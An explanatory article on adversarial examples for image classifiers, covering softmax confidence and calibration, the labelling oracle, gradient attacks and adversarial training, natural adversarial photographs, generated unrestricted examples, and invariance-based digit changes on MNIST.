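# The boundary between adversarial examples and natural inputs: from altered photographs to noise that a classifier labels with confidence

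## Labels, confidence and the standard of correctness

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list and a number for how probable that label is. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a great many adjustable parameters. Engineers train a network by running labelled pictures through it and adjusting the parameters a little at a time to bring its answers closer to the correct labels. These networks match or beat people on pictures like the ones used in training, but they can fail on other inputs in ways that people don't.

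An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen to make a classifier err. The best-known kind is an ordinary photograph altered so slightly that a person sees no difference. At the other extreme is the fooling image, which a classifier labels with near certainty although a person sees no object in it. Between the two are pictures whose object has half turned into something else, and unaltered photographs that classifiers reliably mislabel. Where the legitimate inputs end depends on what one takes an input to be and on who decides what it shows.

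### Pictures as points

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so it is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. If each number is a coordinate, the picture is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Pictures that differ slightly in every pixel are close together in this space, and fading one photograph into another traces a path between their points.

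The space contains 256 to the power 3,072 possible images, or about 10 to the power 7,398. Almost all of them are coloured static. A classifier assigns one of its classes to every image in the space, including the static. The training set specifies labels for some tens of thousands of these images. For the rest, the classifier's label depends on the structure of the network and how training happened to go.

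Three collections of labelled pictures supply most of the experiments in this field:

- MNIST consists of handwritten digits in grey, 28 pixels square (784 dimensions). LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, list 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-10 consists of the 32-pixel colour pictures just described. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, gives 60,000 of them, 50,000 for training, in ten classes that run from airplane to truck.
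- ImageNet is far larger, with over 14 million photographs in more than 20,000 categories. Researchers mostly use a subset of 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million images, the basis of the yearly contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rate in the ImageNet contest as 28.2% in 2010 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained person. An answer counts as an error only if the right class is missing from the program's five best guesses. So ImageNet classification has been close to solved for years on the contest's own test pictures, and the trouble is with other inputs.

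### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes one score $z_k$ for each of its $K$ classes. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Every $p_k$ is positive, and together they sum to one. If the classes are cat, dog and ship and their scores are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Confidence means the probability that the final layer assigns to a label, so here the classifier's label is cat and its confidence is 0.67.

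Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 10 from scores of 2, 1 and 0 gives −8, −9 and −10, which produce the same probabilities. If a low score meant that the picture held little sign of that class, a picture with little sign of any class would produce low scores throughout, and softmax would discard that fact. Increasing the differences has a large effect. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 give the first class a probability above 0.99.

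A standard classifier therefore has no way to answer "none of these". *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) traces this to a closed-world assumption that every input belongs to one of the predefined classes. The closest the classifier can come to abstaining is an even spread, such as 0.1 for each of ten classes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) say they would prefer a nearly even spread on inputs that belong to no class. An even spread would still be ambiguous, because a classifier for cats and dogs might output 0.5 and 0.5 for a blurred animal that is certainly one or the other, or for a teapot. Ordinary training also never uses the even spread as a target, since every training picture has one of the $K$ labels.

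Other designs can reject an input. Goodfellow and colleagues describe an extra output for "rubbish" as the traditional remedy. Another option is to replace softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (2021) explains that these outputs do not depend on one another, so all of them can be "no" at once. Softmax classifiers remain standard, and most experiments on adversarial examples and fooling images use them.

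### Confidence and accuracy

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model calibrated if about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. A model is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, an old five-layer network was close to calibrated, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but clearly overconfident.

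Part of the reason is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For one picture, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right label. If the network labels a training picture correctly with probability 0.9, the loss is about 0.105, and raising the probability to 0.99 cuts it to about 0.010. So even after a large network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising confidence, whether or not accuracy on new pictures rises to match.

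The 2017 finding no longer describes the best models on familiar data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that recent networks tend to be underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time, but its gap was only 0.038. On corrupted or unusual pictures, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy, which worsened calibration in the older models and improved it in most of the newer ones.

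Calibration is measured as an average over a particular set of pictures, so a model can be perfectly calibrated on photographs and still give 0.99 confidence to noise if that set contains no noise. The definition also assumes that each picture has a correct label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the usual methods for correcting calibration assume exactly one correct label per picture, even where human annotators disagree. If a picture has no correct label, high confidence in any class is misplaced, because there is no accuracy for it to match.

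### The labelling oracle

Calling a label wrong requires a standard of correctness. Wang, Gao and Qi (2017), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, complained that earlier definitions omitted this standard. Those definitions required a small change to the picture and a change in the classifier's label. But if the change to the picture turned a 3 into a 5, the classifier would be right to change its label. Wang and colleagues therefore added an oracle, the process that generates the true labels for a task. For pictures, the oracle is often a group of human annotators.

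Their oracle always picks a class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, gave it one more possible verdict:

$$\mathcal{O}: \mathbb{R}^d \to \{1, \dots, C\} \cup \{\bot\}$$

Let $f$ be the classifier and $\mathcal{O}$ an oracle that gives each input its correct class, or $\bot$ if none of the classes fits. In the broad sense, an adversarial example is any input $x^*$ that someone has created so that $f(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x^*)$. A standard classifier cannot output $\bot$, so by this definition it errs on every such input that the oracle labels $\bot$. Tramèr and colleagues set a narrower goal for a robust classifier, which is to agree with the oracle wherever the oracle assigns a class, even on rare and strange inputs. This goal does not cover inputs that the oracle labels $\bot$, and much of the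 literature has the same gap.

In practice the oracle is a panel of people. Tramèr and colleagues had 40 people label digits, some from the MNIST test set and some altered, and counted a digit as changed when at least 70% of the answers agreed on a new label. The evaluators were unanimous on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, but on some altered ones no label reached 70%. A split vote is different from $\bot$, because half the panel may see a 3 and the other half a 5 while everyone is sure it is a digit. The oracle in the formula gives one definite verdict for each point, and a real panel comes closest to that on points far from any boundary.

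People can label far more inputs than any dataset contains. Tramèr and colleagues treat the training distribution as a strict subset of the inputs to which the oracle assigns a class, and MNIST and CIFAR-10 both fit that description. LeCun and colleagues scaled every MNIST digit to fit a box 20 pixels square and centred it by its centre of mass, and about 250 people wrote the training digits. A 7 squeezed into a corner is still a 7, but MNIST contains no such image. Krizhevsky notes that "truck" in CIFAR-10 covers only big trucks, and that pickups belong to neither of the two road-vehicle classes. Most people would probably call a pickup a truck, but someone who had read the dataset's rules would have to answer "none of these". The oracle's answer therefore depends partly on the instructions the panel receives.

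Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it comes from a different source than the training data. Such an input may still have a correct label, as the cornered 7 does, or it may have none, as with static.

### Small changes, and training against them

Attacks on classifiers mostly use gradients. A gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each adjustable number grew a little. Training computes the gradient for the network's parameters and changes them to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient for the 3,072 pixel values, and changes those to raise the loss, which makes the classifier's answer worse. The two computations are nearly the same, so attacks take little computation for anyone who has the network.

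To keep the object in the picture intact, researchers limit the attacker to changes no larger than a perturbation bound, $\varepsilon$. The most common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel value, written $\ell_\infty$; others are straight-line distance ($\ell_2$) and the number of pixels changed ($\ell_0$). With values rescaled from 0 to 1, a usual bound for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$, which lets each of an image's 3,072 values change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. An adversarial example in the narrow sense is an image that lies within $\varepsilon$ of a correctly labelled one but gets a different label from the classifier.

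Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than 1/255, because a picture stored with 8 bits per value loses all detail finer than that. The argument does not apply to a bound of 8/255, where the definition instead assumes that no change within the bound alters the oracle's label.

Adversarial training builds the same assumption into the model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest between two optimisations:

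$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$, within the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, that gives the highest loss $L$ on picture $x$. In practice, it takes repeated gradient steps and moves the change back inside the bound whenever a step leaves it. The outer part adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on these altered pictures. As the network changes, the training procedure generates new altered pictures against the updated network. The label $y$ stays the same throughout. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the procedure "copies labels from nearby points" instead of having a human label the new picture.

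The measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly under every change within the bound, or in practice under the strongest attacks tried. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10. Of the ten public models that *Auto-ART* (2026) covers, the best reaches 70.69% for a bound of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found that adversarial training still substantially reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures.

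### Four cases and two boundaries

Comparing the classifier's label with the oracle's judgment gives four cases. The changed digit in the table comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who turned a 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels. The static comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 network most often classified random noise as a frog.

| Input | Oracle's verdict | Classifier's label | Name |
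|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered 3 | 3 | 3 | Correct label |
| 3 with a slight perturbation, digit intact | 3 | Some other digit | Adversarial example, narrow sense |
| 3 redrawn as a 5 with few changes | 5 | 3 | Invariance-based adversarial example |
| Random static | None of these | Frog, with high confidence | Fooling image |

A natural adversarial example is a photograph that models reliably misclassify even though nobody has perturbed it. This is its only difference from the perturbed 3, since in both cases the oracle assigns the correct class and the model assigns a wrong one.

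The classifier and the oracle each have a boundary between classes, and the classifier makes errors where the two boundaries differ. The perturbed 3 has crossed only the classifier's boundary, so the classifier's label changes while the correct label is still 3. The redrawn 3 has crossed only the oracle's, so the classifier still labels it 3 after the correct label has changed.

The other boundary separates "some class" from "none". As a photograph of a ship fades into static, a person at some point stops seeing a ship. A ten-class softmax network may keep labelling the picture a ship, or switch to frog, but it always gives a label. Research on open-set classification, where some test pictures belong to no known class, treats the two boundaries as separate tasks. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) requires a system both to classify known samples correctly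 and to identify unknown ones. A model with an extra "none" output has a boundary of the second kind, but its position depends on which pictures, out of 10 to the power 7,398, somebody chose as examples of "none".

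## Images that keep their object but are misclassified

### What "small" stands in for

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, wrote the narrow kind of adversarial example as a formula. Let $f$ be the classifier, $o$ the oracle and $\mathcal{T}$ a set of test images. An image $x$ is a perturbation-based adversarial example if $\mathcal{T}$ contains an image $x'$ such that

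$$\|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)$$

The condition $o(x') = o(x)$ requires the correct label to stay the same. The broad definition requires only that the classifier's label be wrong, $o(x) \neq f(x)$, and images that meet it are called unrestricted adversarial examples. Random static meets neither definition, because the oracle $o$ covers only images that look realistic to people.

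The condition $o(x) = o(x')$ is the hardest to check because it requires human judgment. Adversarial training generates a new altered image for every picture on each pass through the data, which is too many to show to a panel of people. As Song and colleagues point out, earlier work took the correct label as known because the altered image was close to a labelled one. Using a small bound on the change in place of a panel means guessing what people would answer, and the guess can be wrong because some small changes do alter what a picture shows.

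A real attacker may not care about the perturbation bound. In an example from Song and colleagues, an attacker could perturb an existing stop sign with stickers or graffiti, or manufacture a new one with a different size and lettering. Either attack works if drivers still see a stop sign and the classifier doesn't.

### The first examples

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a numerical optimiser to search for a tiny change to a photograph that would produce a wrong label. In their best-known pictures, a network labels photographs that look unchanged as ostriches. The altered images often fooled other networks too, including some trained on different pictures, so the errors were not specific to a single training run. Larger random noise caused far fewer errors.

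Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the misclassified images form pockets of extremely low probability. A test set would almost never contain such an image, yet one would lie close to every test image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that the analogy does not explain why training would create such pockets.

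### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler cause that applies even to a classifier with no hidden layers. A linear classifier computes each score as a weighted sum of the pixel values, $w^\top x$. Adding a change $\eta$ to the picture adds $w^\top \eta$ to the score. If no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker increases the score most by adding $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracting it wherever the weight is negative. With $n$ pixel values and weights of average absolute value $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$.

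Take a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 values, and suppose every weight has size 0.01. At the usual bound of 8/255, the aligned change raises the score by

$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

Suppose the scores for cat, dog and ship are 2, 1 and 0, and the attacker raises the dog score to 1.96. The probability of cat falls from 0.67 to 0.48 and the probability of dog rises from 0.24 to 0.46, so the label is still cat. A change aligned with the difference between the two classes' weights would usually lower the cat score as well and change the label to dog.

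If each value instead moves up or down at random by the same 8/255, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3{,}072}$, or about 55, which makes it about 0.017, too little to matter. The two changes are equal in size, measured either by the largest change to a pixel value or by straight-line distance. This would explain why random noise did so little in the 2013 experiments.

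Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close. Engineers favour components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. If so, the gradient of the loss can take the place of the weights, and an attacker can compute a damaging change in one step:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$ on picture $x$ with correct label $y$. This method, called the fast gradient sign method, needs only one gradient computation per picture, whereas the earlier search needed a slow optimisation for each one.

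On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A quarter of the brightness range is a large change, but people can still read the digits easily because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank. On an ImageNet photograph, a change of 0.007 was enough to alter the label from GoogLeNet, a large network of the time.

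A control experiment supports the idea that alignment causes the errors. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the network on digits with random noise of the same size, it still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits. When they trained it on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, the error rate fell to 17.9%, though its average confidence on the digits it still misclassified was 81.4%.

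### A boundary close to the data

Tanay and Griffin accepted the arithmetic but disputed that it explains much. The shift $w^\top \eta$ grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score $w^\top x$, and their ratio stays the same. They tested this with a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, first at 28 × 28 pixels and then with the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200, about fifty times as many pixels. To make the classifier mislabel 99% of the test digits, they had to shift the images by a straight-line distance of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Spread over all the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

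The number of dimensions does seem to explain the gap between the effect of an attack and that of random noise. The effect of noise grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, so it shrinks relative to the score as pictures get larger, while the effect of an aligned change grows in proportion to the score.

Their next objection was a counterexample: a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. They made two classes of images, 100 pixels square, in which the left half is random noise and the right half is all black or all white. A linear classifier trained on these images learns to ignore the left half. Moving an image from the black class in the direction of the classifier's weight vector turns its right half grey, which puts the image on the boundary, and then white. The result is a real member of the other class, so the change of label is correct.

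The alternative they proposed starts from the fact that pictures in a dataset occupy only a thin part of the space of all images. The data is like a flat sheet in a room, with one class on the left half and the other on the right, and the classifier's boundary is like a wall that cuts the sheet down the middle. A wall tilted until it is nearly parallel to the sheet can still cross it along the same line, and so classify every picture as before. But every picture is then close to the wall, in a direction in which real pictures hardly vary.

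Tanay and Griffin calculate the effect of tilting a classifier's boundary when the data's variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary along the low-variance direction from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the labels of only 0.2% of the pictures, so accuracy on a test set would barely change.

They attribute the boundary's tilt to overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidents of its training pictures. They replaced 5% of the black-and-white toy images with pure noise and trained a linear classifier with and without regularisation, which penalises such fitting. The boundary stayed almost upright with regularisation, but without it the classifier fitted every noise image and the boundary tilted sharply. Barely visible, noise-like changes then fooled the classifier, much like the ones that fool GoogLeNet. On 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation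 increased the tilt from about 5% to 92% of a right angle.

All these experiments used linear classifiers, and the remedy has not worked well on deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had already reported that generic forms of regularisation, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, did little to make networks less vulnerable. A classifier can still be highly accurate on a test set while its boundary lies very close to every picture in it, and the linear account alone can't predict when that will happen.

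### Robust accuracy today

Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the training pictures, and the method has improved slowly. RobustBench, a public catalogue of defended models, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* covers the 98 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 8/255. The best labels 75.28% of the test images correctly under attack and 93.6% without an attack. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% under attack in 2017.

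In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues got almost the same accuracy with a different kind of network, 74.97% under attack and 95.76% without. They mixed the real training pictures with ones from a diffusion model, a program that generates an image by removing noise step by step. A small network with a fifth of the training time reached 71.31%, so much of the gain came from size and computation.

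ImageNet is harder, and researchers usually halve the bound to 4/255. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) selected four strong models for an experiment in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. On a sample of 1,000 photographs, the best model scored 79.7% when the photographs were unaltered and 62.3% under AutoAttack.

An attacker can make the most robust CIFAR-10 model mislabel about a quarter of the test pictures. The model gets 6.4% wrong without any attack, and it labels the other 18% or so correctly until someone alters them. Some of these altered pictures may be impossible for anyone to label correctly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people also fail on much of what a leading robust model gets wrong. Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The best undefended model in *VanillaBench*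 gets 0.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, so the most robust model makes nearly thirteen times as many mistakes on them.

### Photographs that nobody altered

Robust accuracy covers only images close to those in an existing test set. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) looked instead for errors on unaltered photographs. Their collection, ImageNet-A, covers 200 ImageNet classes, chosen so that confusing any two would be a gross error, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a mix-up between two breeds of terrier.

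They downloaded photographs of these classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, where users label their own photographs. Two versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, then classified ten crops of each photograph. The researchers discarded a photograph if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, at most 15 times. Finally, they selected by hand the clear photographs that showed only one of the classes.

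For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. The networks failed on 8,925 of them, or 11%. The limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, from which they chose 80. The whole collection has 7,500 photographs, and the researchers estimated their own accuracy on it at about 90%.

A ResNet-50 trained from scratch and not used in the filtering classified 2.17% of the images correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on standard ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. The best model in the 2021 tests, an early vision transformer called DeiT-base, reached 28.2% on the filtered images. These scores are weak evidence about how current networks would perform.

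Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A to 1.68%. If these errors had the same cause as errors on perturbed images, a more robust model would presumably have done better. Training on ten times as much data raised accuracy to 11.41%. Training on 80% of ImageNet-A brought no clear improvement on the other 20%, so the photographs don't seem to share a simple misleading feature that a network could learn to ignore.

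After viewing tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues had the impression that networks rely heavily on colour, texture and background. Networks labelled pictures of hummingbird feeders as "hummingbird" and pictures with snow as "shovel". They labelled successive pictures of one swimming alligator as "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel", among other things. No experiment tested this impression, but it fits how networks are trained, because each training label applies to the whole picture and nothing marks which pixels belong to the object.

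### Images made from scratch

A generative model removes the need for an original photograph. Song and colleagues trained one on labelled pictures to turn a list of random numbers $z$ and a class, such as the digit 3, into a new picture of that class. They then adjusted $z$ by gradient steps until the classifier under attack mislabelled the picture. One term in the search kept $z$ near a random starting point so that the pictures would vary. Another kept a separate classifier's label correct, as a rough check that the picture still showed a 3.

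No labelled picture was close enough to supply the correct class, so the researchers had to ask people. Five online workers labelled each image and could answer "N/A" if it showed nothing legitimate. An attack counted as successful only if the majority chose the intended class. Against the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, 85.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 10.4% for the best published attack within the usual bound. The attack also succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time against two other MNIST networks that had mathematical guarantees against small perturbations. The guarantees still held, because they covered only images close to existing ones.

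Workers shown a generated digit next to a genuine one picked out the generated digit 76.8% of the time for one of the guaranteed networks, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They picked out the altered digit 92.9% of the time when an ordinary attack had changed it heavily enough to succeed about as often as the generated digits did.

Definitions differ on whether an unrestricted adversarial example may look altered. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) require that people rate an altered image as hardly more modified than the original. They showed the output of six attacks to 346 people. Three attacks recolour a photograph and three use diffusion models, and all six failed the test. By this stricter standard, the attacks did not produce unrestricted adversarial examples. By Song and colleagues' definition they could have, since a person can notice an odd colour and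 still name the object.

Researchers in this field also use terms loosely. In *ScoreAdv*, Huang and Tang (2025) steer a diffusion model towards images that a classifier gets wrong. They call the results natural adversarial examples because the images look natural, although they are generated rather than photographed.

To compare robust ImageNet classifiers with people, Reznik and colleagues used a generator to search for images that two classifiers would confidently label differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a total of 1,008 such images. The four classifiers matched a participant's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it at least 85% of the time.

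The two classifiers disagree on every image, so exactly one of them matches any given person, and the four had to average about 50% agreement with people. The figures near 50% are therefore weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem. The experiment could have found one classifier much closer to people than the others, but it didn't. Seventeen other robust models that had no part in making the images provide a better test. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Participants also couldn't answer "neither", so their agreement doesn't prove that each image shows a lion or a race car.

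### What the word "adversarial" describes

"Adversarial" could describe the image itself, how someone found it, or its relation to a particular model. If it described the image itself, an image that is adversarial for one model should be adversarial for the rest. Three of the experiments can check this because the researchers also tested the same images on a model they had not targeted.

| Images | Accuracy of the targeted model | Accuracy of another model |
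|---|---|---|
| Perturbed digits (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 10.6% | 80.4%, same kind of network after adversarial training |
| Unaltered photographs (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 2.17%, ResNet-50 trained afresh | 28.2%, DeiT-base |
| Generated digits (Song and colleagues) | 0% | 95.1%, same design without adversarial training |

The last row is the clearest example. The adversarially trained network misclassified every digit, although people had confirmed that the digits were legible. The same network without that training got nearly all of them right, even though it is far easier to fool with small perturbations. Whether such a digit is adversarial therefore depends on the classifier as well as the pixels. The photographs come closest to being inherently hard, since a whole generation of networks failed on them, but people could name most of them and a newer design classified more than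 a quarter correctly.

The word "adversarial" could instead describe how someone found the image. Hendrycks and colleagues quote a common definition that requires an attacker to have "intentionally designed" the input to cause a mistake, but nobody designed the dragonfly photographs. Stretching "designed" to mean "chosen" would make a photograph on iNaturalist adversarial once a researcher downloads it, even though its pixels and wrong label stay the same.

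Defining adversarial images by their relation to a model covers every case. Song and colleagues' broad definition requires only an image, a classifier and an oracle, not an attacker. Its drawback is that it counts every ordinary mistake as adversarial, including the 6.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures that the most robust model gets wrong. The set of adversarial images also changes whenever someone retrains the model, so no fixed region of the space of pictures contains them.

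The amount of search needed to find an error still matters, because it indicates how often the error occurs without an attacker. The filtering networks failed on 11% of the dragonfly photographs, so anyone who used these networks on iNaturalist would have seen such failures within the first few dozen pictures. The aligned perturbation is much less likely to occur by accident. In the linear example, it shifts the score by 0.96, while random noise of equal size typically shifts the score by 0.017, so camera noise would have to produce a shift 55 times its typical size to do the same harm.

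## Small changes that alter what the image shows

A limit on the size of a perturbation can allow changes that replace the object in a picture. In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple moves the picture a straight-line distance of 19. Random noise spread over the whole picture can move it just as far and be barely visible. A classifier that ignores every change of this size will still label the pineapple "goldfinch".

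### Two kinds of error

Let $x$ be an image that the classifier $f$ labels correctly, and let $x^*$ be an altered version within the bound, so that $\|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon$. Tramèr and colleagues define two kinds of adversarial example:

$$\text{sensitivity-based:} \quad f(x^*) \neq f(x)$$

$$\text{invariance-based:} \quad f(x^*) = f(x), \quad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \quad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \bot$$

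A sensitivity-based example is the familiar, narrow kind of adversarial example, and its definition assumes that the correct label stays the same. In an invariance-based example, the correct label changes but the classifier's label doesn't. The altered image must also show another class, so a smudge doesn't count.

The term "invariance-based" comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), which put no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues added a limit because the attack is trivial without one. An attacker starting from an 8 could present any unaltered image of a different digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8.

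### Why one bound cannot prevent both

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image of the same class as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any image outside that class:

$$\mathcal{O}(x_1) = \mathcal{O}(x) \neq \mathcal{O}(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{dist}(x, x_1) < \text{dist}(x, x_2)$$

Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two images show the same kind of object. Two photographs of different goldfinches usually differ in nearly every pixel, while the goldfinch and pineapple images have the same background.

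Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different class. Suppose it is 19 for the goldfinch, and some noise of size 25 leaves the bird easy to recognise. If engineers train a classifier with a bound of 15, the training doesn't cover the noisy picture, and the classifier may mislabel it. If they raise the bound to 25, the training covers the noisy picture but also teaches the classifier to label the pineapple "goldfinch".

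A classifier that is robust within a bound above $\varepsilon^*$ must mislabel the pineapple, whereas a bound below $\varepsilon^*$ only leaves some pictures uncovered, and the classifier might get those right for other reasons. But $\varepsilon^*$ varies from picture to picture. A bound that is safe for all of them has to be smaller than the smallest $\varepsilon^*$ in the dataset, and in a photograph with a small object, a change that is small in straight-line distance is enough to cover the object up.

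### Digits that become other digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, which they considered the only dataset on which networks had become robust to large perturbations. One of their programs changed as few pixels as possible. To turn an 8 into another digit, it made copies of training digits with other labels, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted or resized. It found the copy closest to the 8 and marked the pixels where the two differed by more than half the brightness range. Many of these differences, such as a stroke that ended slightly lower, had nothing to do with which digit the image showed. So the program grouped the marked pixels into clusters, tried changing every combination of clusters, and used a generative model to score how much each result resembled the new digit. Leaving out the unnecessary clusters halved the number of changed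 pixels on average.

A simpler program faded the original towards a chosen target digit as far as an $\ell_\infty$ bound allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the bound.

The panel of 40 people then labelled the changed images, and a change counted as successful if the image met the 70% rule for a new label.

| Change allowed | Success rate, program | Success rate, by hand |
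|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (about 26 of 784 on average) | 55% | not reported |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 88% |

The gap between 37% and 88% shows that the program missed most of the label-changing images within the larger bound, so its rates are minimum estimates of the share of digits that a small change can turn into another digit.

The researchers then tested how often classifiers gave the successfully changed images the panel's new label. An undefended network did so for 80% of the few-pixel images, 33% of those changed within a bound of 0.3 and 51% of those at 0.4. For a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues at a bound of 0.3, the figures were 56%, 0% and 16%. Binary-ABS, a different type of defence, has a robust accuracy of 60% at 0.4 by the usual measure, but it matched the panel on only 8% of the successful images at that bound.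 Each percentage is based on a few dozen images. The results fit the prediction that robustness to large changes makes a classifier miss changes of class. The undefended network also missed many of these changes, so robust training worsened a fault that ordinary training had already produced.

Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained against changes below 0.1 did worse on these images than the undefended network. The problem is therefore not limited to bounds as large as 0.4, which one could call a careless choice. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so with a bound of 0.5 an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square.

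### A correct proof about the wrong label

In 2019 Zhang, Chen and colleagues published a classifier with a mathematical proof that its robust accuracy on the MNIST test set is at least 87% at a bound of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their altered digits at that bound. The classifier agreed with the panel on about 60% of the 100 images made by the program (the paper gives both 60% and 63%) and on 12% of the hand-made ones, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

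These figures follow almost directly from the success rates in the table. The certified classifier gave the original label to 96% of the program's images. A classifier that always keeps the original label will agree with people on roughly 63% of the program's images, the ones that didn't count as changed, and on 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the classifier keeps the original label, which people no longer gave to the changed digits. A stronger guarantee of the same kind would therefore not have raised the agreement.

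A classifier can miss visible changes of class and still do well on the MNIST test set, because the dataset's centred, upright digits include few images that would expose this failure. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, although the amount of ink should generally be a poor guide to which digit is shown. Noise of size 0.4 also leaves this count unchanged, because a blank pixel stays below 0.5 and a fully inked one stays above it.

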